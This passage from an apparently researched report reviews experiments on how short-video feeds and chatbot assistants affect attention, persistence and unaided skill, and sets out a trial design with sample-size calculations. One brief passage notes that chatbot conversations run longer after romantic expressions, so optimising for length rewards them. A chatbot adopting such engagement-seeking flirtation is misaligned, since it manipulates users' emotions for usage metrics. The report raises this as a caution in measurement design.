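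In experiments on particular apps, people often switch to other activities or don't comply. Collis and Eggers (2022), in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, capped students' use of Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat at ten minutes a day and tracked their devices over three quarters of an academic year. The students used instant messaging instead, and their total time on devices did not fall.

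Compliance was even worse in studies by Bradley and colleagues, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. The researchers asked young adults, who had been spending nearly three hours a day on social media, to keep to about 30 minutes. Only 10% of the 346 people given a limit kept to it for even one week. In a later study with a 60-minute limit and daily reminders, more than half missed the target on all 21 days. Well-being didn't improve, and the studies did not report on attention. We can learn almost nothing about the effects of using less social media from an intention-to-treat result in such a trial, because hardly anyone kept to the limit.

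The Castelo trial did better partly because Freedom's locked mode stops people from turning off the block inside the app, and partly because its participants wanted to cut back. McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone* overstates even that success when it says that a quarter of participants "went the full two weeks offline". The standard was 10 days out of 14, and people could still use their laptops.

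Most of the newer trials that restrict phones or social media don't include an attention test. *The influence of smartphone reduction on heart rate variability* (Dale, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a crossover trial that measured mental health and heart rate in 111 students who cut their phone use to under two hours a day. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep* reports a trial without an attention task, in which 67 Flemish students limited social media to half an hour a day.

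A trial registered by the New York Institute of Technology is closer to what is needed. FindATrial's *A week without social media to improve attention* describes a plan to give 50 young adults the SART and a Stroop test before and after a week in which half of them stay off all social media. With 25 people in each group and the same retest correlation of .65, such a trial has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. That is three times the gain in the Castelo trial, so a null result would be uninformative.

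### Ten minutes with a feed

Laboratory experiments avoid the compliance problem because the researcher is in the room, but they can show only short-lived effects. In *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions* (Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues, 2023), 60 people in Germany judged whether strings of letters were real words, pressing one key for yes and another for no. They also had to remember to press a third key whenever the word was "blue", "purple" or "green", which happened 16 times in each round. Remembering to carry out an intention like this is called prospective memory. Between two rounds, people took a ten-minute break in which they scrolled TikTok or Twitter, watched a YouTube video or rested.

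After TikTok, accuracy on the colour words fell from 80% to 49% (roughly 13 of the 16 to 8), but it stayed about the same in the other three groups. Accuracy at judging ordinary words didn't change in any group. Judging ordinary words is closer to a sustained attention test, so the experiment is better evidence that scrolling TikTok makes people forget what they meant to do than that it makes them unable to concentrate.

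The comparison between platforms is weaker than it looks, because the researchers assigned each person either to rest or to the app that person already used most. This gave people a feed tailored to them, but people who mostly use TikTok may differ from those who mostly use Twitter. The resting group's accuracy on the colour words was about 95% after the break and had hardly changed, so the TikTok group seems to have started well behind. That doesn't explain a fall of 31 points, but it suggests that the groups weren't alike. They also had only 15 people each.

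Chiossi and colleagues suspect the combination of video and rapid changes of subject, since Twitter has the rapid changes without much video and a single YouTube video has no changes of subject. *Context-switching in short-form videos* (Barton and Smyth, 2025) tested the speed of the changes more directly. Its 45 participants either swiped through short videos as often as they liked, swiped a limited amount or watched no videos. Unlimited swiping made prospective memory worse, as before. Limited swiping improved it, and nobody has a good explanation for this. With about 15 people per group, one of these results may well be due to chance.

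Other laboratory results suggest that something other than the feed may impair attention. *Effects of Glucose Tablet Candy Ingestion on Attention Following Smartphone Use* summarises earlier trials in which 45 minutes of social networks or internet searching on a phone slowed responses on the psychomotor vigilance task and increased errors on a go/no-go task. If searching does this too, the cause could be tiredness from screen use. SDSU (2025), the news service of San Diego State University, describes a study that linked TikTok scrolling to poorer focus on a later reading task. People who considered themselves easily distracted were affected about as much as people who didn't, so users may be poor judges of their own risk.

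### Device, app or algorithm

Almost none of these experiments tested a recommender system's effect on attention by itself. They changed other things, or changed the recommender along with everything around it.

| What the researchers changed | Example | What changed along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access on the phone | Castelo and colleagues | Feeds, alerts, games, news, e-mail and maps |
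| Time in certain apps | van Wezel and colleagues; Collis and Eggers | Ranking, friends' posts and alerts, plus whatever people used instead |
| What people did in a ten-minute break | Chiossi and colleagues | Length of video, format, personalisation and the kind of user |
| How often people could swipe | Barton and Smyth | The number of videos people saw |

If attention improves when people lose mobile internet, the recommender might be responsible, but so might losing access to work e-mail while commuting. Removing only TikTok narrows the cause to TikTok, but can't separate the effect of its ranking from the effects of its endless supply of clips, its sound or its alerts. To test the recommender, researchers have to leave the app and its videos in place and randomly assign people to different ways of choosing and ordering what they see.

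The closest example is a planned trial in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public list of randomised trials. The researchers plan to recruit about 900 undergraduates and explore strategies that include limiting algorithm-driven content and managing screen time. The outcomes include attention in class, grades and sleep. If the same students receive both strategies, the researchers won't be able to separate the effect of changing the algorithm from the effect of spending fewer hours on screens.

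Changing only a feed's algorithm affects both what people watch and how long they watch, since people watch less when the ranking gets worse. Suppose a company gives half its users a feed in order of posting, their viewing falls from 90 minutes a day to 60, and their d-prime rises slightly. The change of algorithm caused the rise, whether through different content or less viewing. But if the whole gain came from watching 30 minutes less, a daily time limit might do as much good as a new algorithm. The company would need a third group, with the old ranking and a 60-minute cap, to find out.

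## What does using conversational AI do to attention and persistence?

No published study seems to measure lasting change in sustained attention after people use a chatbot. Most experiments on conversational AI give people an assistant for a few minutes, take it away, and measure how well they work alone and how readily they give up. In several, these people did worse than people who had never had the assistant. The reason is much less clear, and the effect shrank when researchers ran the experiment more carefully.

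### Ten minutes with an assistant

The best-known evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited through Prolific. In the first, 191 people did 12 fraction problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, while 163 people worked alone. The problems ranged from sums like 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right number. Then the sidebar disappeared, and both groups did the same three problems without help. People had been told that the assistant wouldn't always be available, but they didn't know when they would lose it.

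The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and better controls. In the third, 201 people answered multiple-choice questions about pairs of short texts, five with the assistant and then three without. Each session took about 15 minutes, and people had the assistant for most of it. The table gives the average shares of the three unaided problems that people solved and skipped, with the assistant group first.

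| | First fractions experiment | Second fractions experiment | Reading experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 185 and 120 | 308 and 277 | 85 and 83 |
| Solved | .57 and .74 | .71 and .77 | .76 and .89 |
| Effect size for solving | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Skipped | .20 and .11 | .10 and .07 | .08 and .01 |
| Effect size for skipping | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second fractions experiment (p = .24). That experiment's gap in solving was also modest in absolute terms, at one extra unsolved problem for every five or six people.

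### The people missing from the first experiment

The first experiment had a selection problem. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, along with a few who failed an attention check. But people with the assistant could solve the practice problems by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) but only 6 of the 191 in the assistant group (3%).

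Random assignment should have put about the same share of weak students in both groups. If so, roughly 44 people who would have been dropped had they worked alone stayed in the assistant group's results. Suppose they solved none of the three test problems. The other 141 people in the group must then have solved

.57 × 185 / 141 = .75

of theirs, which is as good as the control group. Some of the 44 would surely have solved something, so this is an extreme case. Still, it means the first experiment can't show that the assistant did any harm.

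Liu and colleagues acknowledged this flaw and fixed it in their second experiment. Everyone attempted three easy problems without help before the assistant appeared, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude, dropping 12% of the assistant group and 13% of the control group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the test, so that both groups lost a source of help. The gap in solve rates fell from 17 percentage points in the first experiment to 6 in the second. Among people who got all three early problems right, the assistant group still did worse on the test (.78 against .85) but didn't skip problems significantly more often.

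The second experiment has a smaller weakness in its instructions. The researchers encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but told the assistant group to use the AI however they liked. More people in the control group were therefore probably using pen and paper by the time of the test, which could account for part of the six-point gap on the fractions test.

### What a skipped problem means

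Liu and colleagues take the extra skipping as a sign that people had become less persistent. Other explanations fit the same numbers.

One possible explanation is that the control group had more practice. They had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems by hand and seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. They had already done the first test problem, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, during practice. The assistant group had seen it too, but many had only copied the answer.

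Most of the gap in solve rate between the assistant and control groups came from wrong answers rather than skipped problems, which suggests that practice matters. The solve rate combines the two because a skipped problem counted as unsolved. In the second experiment, the assistant group solved 79% of the problems they attempted (.71/.90), and the control group solved 83% (.77/.93). If the assistant group had skipped no more than the control group, and solved the extra problems at its usual rate, its overall score would have risen by about two of the missing six points. By the same calculation, skipping also accounts for roughly 40% of the gap in the other two experiments.

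Practice is a less likely explanation in the reading experiment, because five short passages don't teach anyone much about reading. But the assistant group had only about 20 skips out of 255, against two or three out of 249 in the control group, so a handful of people could have produced the difference. Liu and colleagues also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could read the texts that fast.

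Another possibility is a contrast effect, in which an ordinary task feels worse after an easy one. Someone who has just had a dozen problems solved in seconds may find the next one tedious, but only for a few hours. This is close to Liu and colleagues' idea that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers. They suggest that the effect could build up with repeated use, but they tested people only in the minutes after losing access to the assistant.

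Experiments on workplace tasks offer some support for a contrast effect. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four online experiments with 3,562 people. According to Fortune (2025), intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20% when people went from working with AI to working alone. These figures reflect how people said they felt and don't measure whether they gave up.

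Skipping may also have been a sensible choice. Pay didn't depend on the answers, so skipping all three problems only let people finish sooner. The control group had the same incentive, so it can't explain a difference between the groups by itself. But people who have just watched software do fractions instantly may see less point in doing them by hand for a stranger. They might work as hard as ever on something they cared about.

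A real loss of persistence should show up on other kinds of hard task. Researchers could test this by giving people an assistant for fractions and then timing how long they keep trying at a word puzzle that nobody had help with. None of the three experiments did this, as each tested people on the same sort of problem that the assistant had been solving. They also didn't test sustained attention. Three problems take too little time to show a decline over minutes, and a wrong answer could come from a lapse in attention or from forgetting how to divide fractions.

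### Do other experiments find the same thing?

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, August 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. In this experiment, which had preregistered hypotheses and analysis, 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-problem test without help. Those who had practised with an assistant solved 62% of the test problems, and those who had practised alone solved 65%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

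That result is compatible with the earlier one. It is a loss of about 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from a loss of about 0.32 to a gain of about 0.14. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect an effect of 0.30, so they had only about an even chance of detecting one of 0.20. When this result is averaged with the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, with more weight on the larger study, the loss is about 0.16 (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30). This suggests that using AI slightly lowers unaided scores on average, at least on fractions when people are tested a few minutes later.

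The two assistants also behaved differently. By default, Maier and colleagues' assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only on request. Just 39% of people with the plain assistant ever requested one. The researchers also told people beforehand that the test would be unaided, so the lack of help was not a surprise. They recorded wrong answers but not whether people gave up, so their experiment provides little evidence about persistence.

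They did ask how much mental effort the problems had required, on a nine-point scale. If losing an assistant makes ordinary work feel harder, the assistant group should have given higher ratings. It averaged 7.77, compared with 7.57 for people who had worked alone throughout. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

People paid for good work may not do worse after using AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve by replying to an email from their boss, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Everyone then answered questions without help. The best performers could earn about 18 dollars in gift cards, more than 15 hours' pay at the local minimum wage. People who had used AI did no worse on these questions, and AI users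 with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

But the later questions were about the same business case, including what had caused the problem. People who had read the assistant's good explanation could repeat it, so the test favoured the AI group, which a new set of fraction problems would not have done. The high pay also makes this a test of capacity more than of persistence.

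In a smaller experiment, people spent longer on puzzles after a period when they could get help for a few points. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. In the middle phase, some people could spend a small number of points to have the computer reveal where one object went, while others had no help. The researchers randomly varied how many points the help required. In the last phase, when nobody had help, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. People who had been offered help for the fewest points took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help.

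Slower work with the same accuracy is consistent with being out of practice, and it is the opposite of giving up. However, each group had only about 40 people, and the "AI" was a button that revealed correct answers, not a conversation. Excluding 14 people for repeatedly leaving the puzzle's screen could also have hidden an effect on attention.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

In the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the assistant group how they had mostly used it. The 189 who said they used it to get answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 82 who said they asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, close to the control group's 77% and 7%. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, this comparison doesn't by itself show that getting answers does harm and getting hints doesn't.

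People chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons aren't necessarily causal, and note that the groups had done about equally well on the early problems. But three easy problems can't distinguish people very finely. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant had worked alone, just as the control group had, so the assistant can hardly have changed them. Yet they solved 89% of the test problests, compared with the control group's 77%. That 12-point gap, as large as the one between the control group and the people who asked for answers, probably reflects the kind of person who ignores an assistant.

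Maier and colleagues also found that people who asked for more complete answers did worse on the test. But people with little confidence in their fraction skills were much more likely to ask for them, which is a reason to doubt that asking for them caused the lower scores. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for confidence, though a single question about confidence is a rough measure of how good somebody is at fractions.

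Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had people solve a board-game position with an assistant's help and then similar positions without it. In one study 139 people played Connect Four, and in another 111 played Othello. People whose conversation logs showed them typing out their own reasoning did better on the later positions (a correlation of .36), and people who asked outright for the solution did worse (−.22). The assistant always had the best move available, so differences in the quality of its advice don't explain this.

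Differences between the players might explain the result. The researchers excluded people who called themselves skilled and had a few measures of ability from before the assistant appeared, but someone who can put a plan into words may still have understood the game better from the start. Testing whether thinking aloud helps would require randomly assigning people to do it.

### Assistants that leave people able to work alone

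Some experiments avoid this problem by randomising how an assistant behaves. The best known is a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 secondary-school students practising mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better in practice than students without it, but 17% worse in the exam that followed. Another version of the assistant had guardrails and gave students hints instead of answers, which Li and colleagues say avoided much of the harm. But Maier and colleagues point out that guardrails haven't been shown to make students do better than those who had no AI.

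Exam results of this kind measure what students learned, and so does André Barcaui's trial of how much students remembered after studying with ChatGPT. People can learn less without any change in their attention.

Users dislike an assistant that withholds answers, so Maier and colleagues left the answers available. After each problem, they showed some participants a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for on the next problem. These participants asked for full answers less often and solved about 65% of the test problems, compared with about 60% for the others.

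The evidence for that gain is thin. The result passed the planned one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction only (p = .030), but the ordinary 95% confidence interval just includes no effect. People without any assistant also scored .65, so at best the message undid the damage from using one. Maier and colleagues also tried giving fewer points for answers obtained with more help, which made people use the assistant less but did not improve their scores on the unaided test.

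An assistant can also comment on work that a person has already done. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes a trial in which 459 secondary-school students wrote essays in English as a foreign language. Students who got feedback from a language model improved their drafts slightly more than students who got none (d = 0.19). Their advantage on a new essay afterwards was smaller (d = 0.13) and could be due to chance, but there was no sign of harm.

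*Beyond Access* (2026) reports a larger benefit in a university statistics course. On one quiz taken without help, students who had used an assistant in a guided way scored 23 points higher than students who hadn't used one (confidence interval 5 to 39 points). Because the researchers grouped students by how they had actually behaved, the difference may reflect conscientious students being more likely to follow the guidance. The differences on the final exam weren't statistically significant.

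For a developer worried about persistence, the most promising idea in these studies is to give full answers only when people ask for them. That is a guess based on comparing different experiments, since Maier and colleagues didn't include an assistant that volunteers the answer. None of these trials reported whether hints or messages made people give up less often.

### Brain activity while writing essays

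*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, released in 2025, received far more publicity than any of these experiments. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded electrical activity through their scalps. Over three sessions, 18 people wrote with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was least closely coordinated.

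That measurement was taken while people had help, and someone who lets software draft an essay is doing less work. A taxi passenger has a lower heart rate than a cyclist on the same road, but that doesn't show that the taxi has weakened the passenger's heart. The claim of a lingering effect, called "cognitive debt" in the paper, depends on a fourth session that only 18 people attended. Nine who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and nine who had been writing unaided used ChatGPT.

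The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided from the start. But they were writing without tools for the first time in the study, while the others had already had several sessions of practice. With nine people in each group, the difference between the groups is uncertain by about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so only a very large effect would be detectable. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

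By contrast, The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, describes a study of 64 design students in which those using AI tools had higher concentration levels, as estimated from EEG, than those using traditional software. The design students were directing the tools, while some of the essay writers may have been copying from them. Neither set of recordings showed how well people could concentrate once they stopped using the tools.

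### Attention itself

The few studies that mention attention don't test the ability to sustain it. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) tracked people's eyes during a simulated rescue that they carried out with help from a language model. Participants worked more efficiently but looked at the rescue less and at the chat window more, and novices relied on the model more than experts did. This shift in attention during use could matter a lot to someone monitoring a real emergency, but it doesn't show any change in what people can do afterwards.

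Clinical research offers slightly more direct evidence. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, describes a trial in which adults with ADHD spent three weeks learning about their condition with the support of a chatbot. Their symptoms of inattention fell, but so did those of a comparison group that used a conventional app without a chatbot. The improvement may therefore have come from the teaching, people's expectations or the passage of time.

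The closest precedent for a longer trial is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 981 people used a ChatGPT-like assistant, with random assignment determining whether they typed or spoke and what sort of conversation they had. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The study measured psychosocial outcomes, such as loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

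The assigned conditions made no overall difference to these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so this finding has the same weakness as the surveys of heavy video viewers. The trial does show that researchers can keep nearly a thousand people using an assigned chatbot for a month. Adding gradCPT at the start and end would have taken each person about ten minutes. The scores could have shown whether one kind of chatbot was worse for attention than another, but not whether any of them was worse than having none, because everyone in the trial had a chatbot.

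## How could a developer design a test that would detect harm or benefit?

Technology companies already run randomised experiments on their users routinely, so they have most of what a good test of attention needs. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run over 100,000. Most of these are A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users version A of a feature and others version B, then compares what they do.

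### What ordinary A/B tests miss

Companies use A/B tests mainly to predict later use from early use. For example, a team might use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to estimate how a new ranking will affect the number of daily users in six months. Most tests last two weeks or less, and the predictions are often good enough to act on. When Netflix researchers compared 200 tests, they found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But a feed that made people worse at concentrating on other things might well bring them back more often, which would improve the company's usage metrics.

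Short tests can also mislead companies about engagement itself. Facebook once removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues think such reversals are rare, but expect them in a few areas, including changes to content quality.

Chatbot companies run similar tests. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group. More users of the new version came back, their total active time didn't change, and their sessions were 19% shorter. Shorter sessions could mean people got help faster or lost patience sooner. If everyone had also taken a four-minute attention test, groups that large would have let the company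 detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in attention.

Long conversations aren't a good sign either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that when the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. A team that rewarded length would therefore also reward expressions of romantic interest.

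### Asking a precise question

"Does our app harm attention?" is too vague to test. A testable question specifies the people, the alternative to the product, the outcome and the timing. For a video feed, it might be:

A developer could study adults who watch at least 90 minutes of short videos a day, with one group watching as usual for eight weeks and another watching an hour less each day. Everyone would then stop watching for two weeks before taking the gradCPT, a test of sustained attention. The developer would check whether the group that watched as usual had a lower d-prime, which measures how well people distinguish targets from non-targets.

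A chatbot test might study adults who use one for work or study on most days, with three days a week without it as the comparison. The company should also decide beforehand which changes would count as harmful or beneficial, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends. Otherwise, if people respond faster but make more mistakes, the team can call the result harmful or beneficial as it prefers.

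### Choosing the comparison

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whom the company keeps on an older or reduced version of a product. Holdouts are cheap and can run for a year or more because the users in them don't have to do anything. But these users still have the product, so if last year's feed was as distracting as this year's, the two groups will score the same however much harm both feeds do. A company can compare having the product with not having it only once, before the full launch. For example, a messaging app that is about to add a chatbot could give it to a random half of its users three months early.

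A developer can test a recommender system by changing its ranking and leaving the rest of the app alone. To test a chatbot, the developer can have it give hints first and the full answer only when the user asks. These tests can show which design is better for attention, but not whether using the product is better or worse than not using it.

To detect harm or benefit, the developer needs some people to use the product less. It can't force them to, but it can pay a randomly chosen group to cut down, which researchers call an encouragement design. Asking for a moderate cut may work better than asking people to quit. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a week-long German trial in which some people gave up their smartphones and others cut their use by an hour a day. Well-being improved more in the second group, and the gains lasted better over the next four months.

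The protocol below combines these comparisons for each product.

| | Video feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Usual-product group | Feed as it is | Chatbot as it is |
| Less-use group | Payment for watching an hour a day less short video, in any app | Payment for three days a week without any chatbot |
| Altered-product group | Posts from followed accounts, newest first | Hints first, full answers on request |
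| Measure of exposure | Minutes of short video in all apps | Days of use, and share of requests for a finished answer |
| Break before the final test | Two weeks | One week |

The main comparison is between the usual-product and less-use groups. The altered-product group helps the team decide what to change. Comparing it with the less-use group helps separate the effect of a new ranking from the effect of watching less.

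### Randomising people and timing the tests

Everyone should take the baseline tests before the software assigns them to a group. Most people who find the tests too tedious will then leave before assignment, so their leaving can't make the groups different. The software should also randomise people who say they struggle to stop using the product separately from those who don't, so that each group gets the same share of people who struggle.

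Friends assigned to different conditions could affect each other's results, because they send each other videos and talk about the study. *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity* plans a trial that will randomise whole groups of young friends together. This requires more people, since friends resemble each other. The sample size must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × c, where m is the size of a friend group and c is the correlation between friends' scores. With groups of five and a correlation of .05, the trial would need 20% more people. The researchers should recruit every member of a friend group before assigning it, because knowing the assignment could affect who agrees to join.

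Participants then use their assigned version for eight weeks. Sigerson and colleagues report that a change in social media ranking takes about a month to reach half its long-term effect on the number of daily users. If attention changed on a similar schedule, eight weeks would capture about three quarters of the eventual effect. A company could check this estimate by continuing the test with a smaller group for a year.

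Participants take the tests again in week eight, while they are still using the product. All three groups then go without it, for two weeks if it is the feed and for one week if it is the chatbot, because many people need the chatbot for work. They take the tests a third time at the end of this break, which shows whether any difference seen in week eight has lasted.

Chatbot researchers have rarely looked for lasting effects. In *Beyond Feeling Better*, Wang, Young and colleagues (2026) examined the titles and abstracts of 91 papers on emotional-support chatbots and similar systems, and found none that reported measuring what users could do for themselves or following users over time. They propose including periods without the chatbot in any evaluation.

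### What to measure

The company has to choose its primary outcome, the one result on which it will base its main claim, before anyone sees the data. In this protocol, the primary outcome is d-prime on the four-minute gradCPT at the end of the break. The company should publish that choice in advance, along with its rules for excluding careless participants.

Participants next take two tests of attention control, Flanker Squared (from Burgoyne and colleagues) and the antisaccade task. Only Flanker Squared rewards speed, so a change in both scores would be hard to explain as people getting faster or slower. Participants take all the tests in a quiet room with their phone elsewhere. They use a computer with a keyboard because the antisaccade task doesn't fit on a phone. Using a computer also makes swiping habits less likely to affect the scores, but it excludes people who own only a phone.

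The persistence task can use the "skip" button and flat pay from Liu and colleagues' study, but with word puzzles that the chatbot hasn't been solving for people, including some that are too hard for most participants. The software records how long people try before skipping. Easy puzzles at baseline identify who can solve this type of puzzle. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use AI during their test, which may not be enough for people who have been using a chatbot for eight weeks. The software can record when a participant leaves the test window, but it can't detect the use of a second device.

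The researchers can use experience sampling as Castelo and colleagues did, texting people four times a week to ask how they felt, from 1 to 10. Mood rose steadily across the first eight messages in the group without mobile internet and didn't change significantly in the group still waiting its turn. A questionnaire at the end would not have shown that the rise was gradual. In an attention trial, the texts would ask how focused people had been in the last ten minutes and whether anything had interrupted them.

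Device logs show whether people changed what they did. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep* measured social media use separately from messaging and total phone time. The restricted group cut social media from 84 to 20 minutes a day. Messaging stayed at about 47 minutes, and total phone time fell from 198 to 129 minutes. Total time fell by about as much as social media time, so people hadn't just moved to other apps on their phones. The logs couldn't show whether they had moved to a laptop.

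### How many people?

Suppose the company wants to detect an effect of d = 0.10. It chooses the usual 5% two-sided test, which looks for harm and benefit alike, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 2 × 7.85 / 0.01 ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by d², halving the effect size quadruples the required sample size.

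Baseline scores reduce it. People who did well on gradCPT before the trial will mostly do well afterwards, whichever group they are in, and a statistical adjustment can remove that predictable part of the variation. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the multiplier as 1 − r², where r is the correlation between baseline and final scores. The Squared tasks have a retest correlation of .67, and the four-minute gradCPT is probably similar, so

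1,570 × (1 − .67²) ≈ 865

Subtracting each person's baseline score from their final score uses the same data less efficiently. The sample-size multiplier is then 2 − 2r, which gives about 1,035 people.

Castelo and colleagues kept 67% of participants through all three surveys, so 30% dropout is a realistic assumption. To end up with 865 people per group, the company needs to recruit 865 / 0.70, or about 1,235 per group. If it collected usable attention scores from only 52% of participants, as Castelo's team did, it would need to recruit about 1,660 per group.

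The required sample size increases most when people don't change their behaviour as assigned. Suppose the less-use group cuts its viewing by half an hour a day instead of an hour, and the effect on attention is proportional to the cut. The difference between the groups is then 0.05 instead of 0.10, and the trial needs four times as many people.

| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | People per group |
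|---|---|
| d = 0.10, no baseline test | 1,570 |
| Adjustment for a baseline score correlating .67 | 865 |
| 30% dropout | 1,235 |
| Half the intended change in use | 4,940 |

In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, the economist David McKenzie explains that this loss is milder when the people who would benefit most are also the most likely to take part. In his example, a trial that is almost certain to detect an effect when everyone complies has a 65% chance when half do. If the half who comply are exactly those with the most to gain, the chance is 90%. With a video feed the opposite could easily happen, because the people who can't stop watching may be the ones it harms most. The trial would then need more than four times as many people.

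Two groups of 4,940 people would be large for a university laboratory but not for a company with a hundred million users. Paying each participant 40 dollars would cost about 400,000 dollars.

The calculation could be wrong because the correlation of .67 may not hold for ten weeks. Walters and colleagues examined 464 correlations from 20 health trials and found an average of .50, with lower values for longer gaps between measurements. Those correlations came from patients' own reports, not attention tests, but if the correlation here were .50, the trial would need about 1,180 people per group instead of 865, before allowing for dropout.

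The other problem is measurement noise, which, as noted earlier, would shrink a loss of 0.10 in people's stable ability to about 0.08. That raises the required sample size from 865 to about 1,290. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) shows that noise matters when researchers compare groups, although several papers have claimed it doesn't.

Testing people more often solves both problems. Averaging three sessions at each point, on different days, would raise the correlation from .67 to about .86 if good and bad days are independent. The trial would then need only about 480 people per group to detect the same loss in stable ability. Three sessions are more of a nuisance than one, so extra dropout would offset some of this saving.

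### The smallest effect that matters

The company needs to justify 0.10 as the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest change that would matter, and fix it before seeing the data. Medicine has a good method for this. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients with back pain begin to say they feel "slightly better" when their rating on a 100-millimetre pain scale changes by about 9 millimetres. Researchers could look for a similar threshold on gradCPT by asking people, or those who work with them, when a change in concentration becomes noticeable.

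Without such a threshold, 0.10 standard deviations is a reasonable choice. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* used it for lack of a better basis. On gradCPT it amounts to about one extra wrong press on a mountain, and it is about half the gain in the Castelo trial. One person would not notice a change that small. But if 10% of users have attention poor enough to cause them trouble, lowering everybody's by 0.10 would raise that share to about 11.9%, which is nearly two million more people among a hundred million users.

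*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) suggests that researchers with no other basis for choosing the smallest effect that matters can use the smallest one they have the resources to test for. This is a poor rule for a company testing its own product. With 100 people in each group, the smallest effect it could reliably rule out would be about 0.41 standard deviations, twice the gain from blocking mobile internet for two weeks. The company could then call its product safe without ruling out harms smaller than that.

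### Why "no significant effect" does not mean safe

A result that isn't statistically significant means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may be just as compatible with a large one. Lakens found that 108 articles in one psychology journal used the words "no effect", almost always because a result was not significant.

In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues randomly assigned 30 adults to do eight problem-solving and language exercises over four weeks, with or without ChatGPT. The two groups' scores on four standard intelligence subtests changed by similar amounts, and the researchers concluded that AI had made people more efficient without changing their underlying abilities. But with 15 people in each group and a retest correlation of .67, the difference between the groups would be uncertain by about half a standard deviation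 either way, so the researchers could have missed considerable harm or benefit.

An equivalence test starts by assuming that the product has an effect, in either direction, at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, and checks whether the data rule that out. Researchers run two one-sided tests, one to check whether the effect is reliably above −0.10 and the other to check whether it is reliably below 0.10. If both succeed, they can treat the effect as too small to matter.

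Suppose 945 people finish in each group, so that after baseline adjustment the standard error is 0.034, and the usual-product group scores 0.02 lower. The tests give

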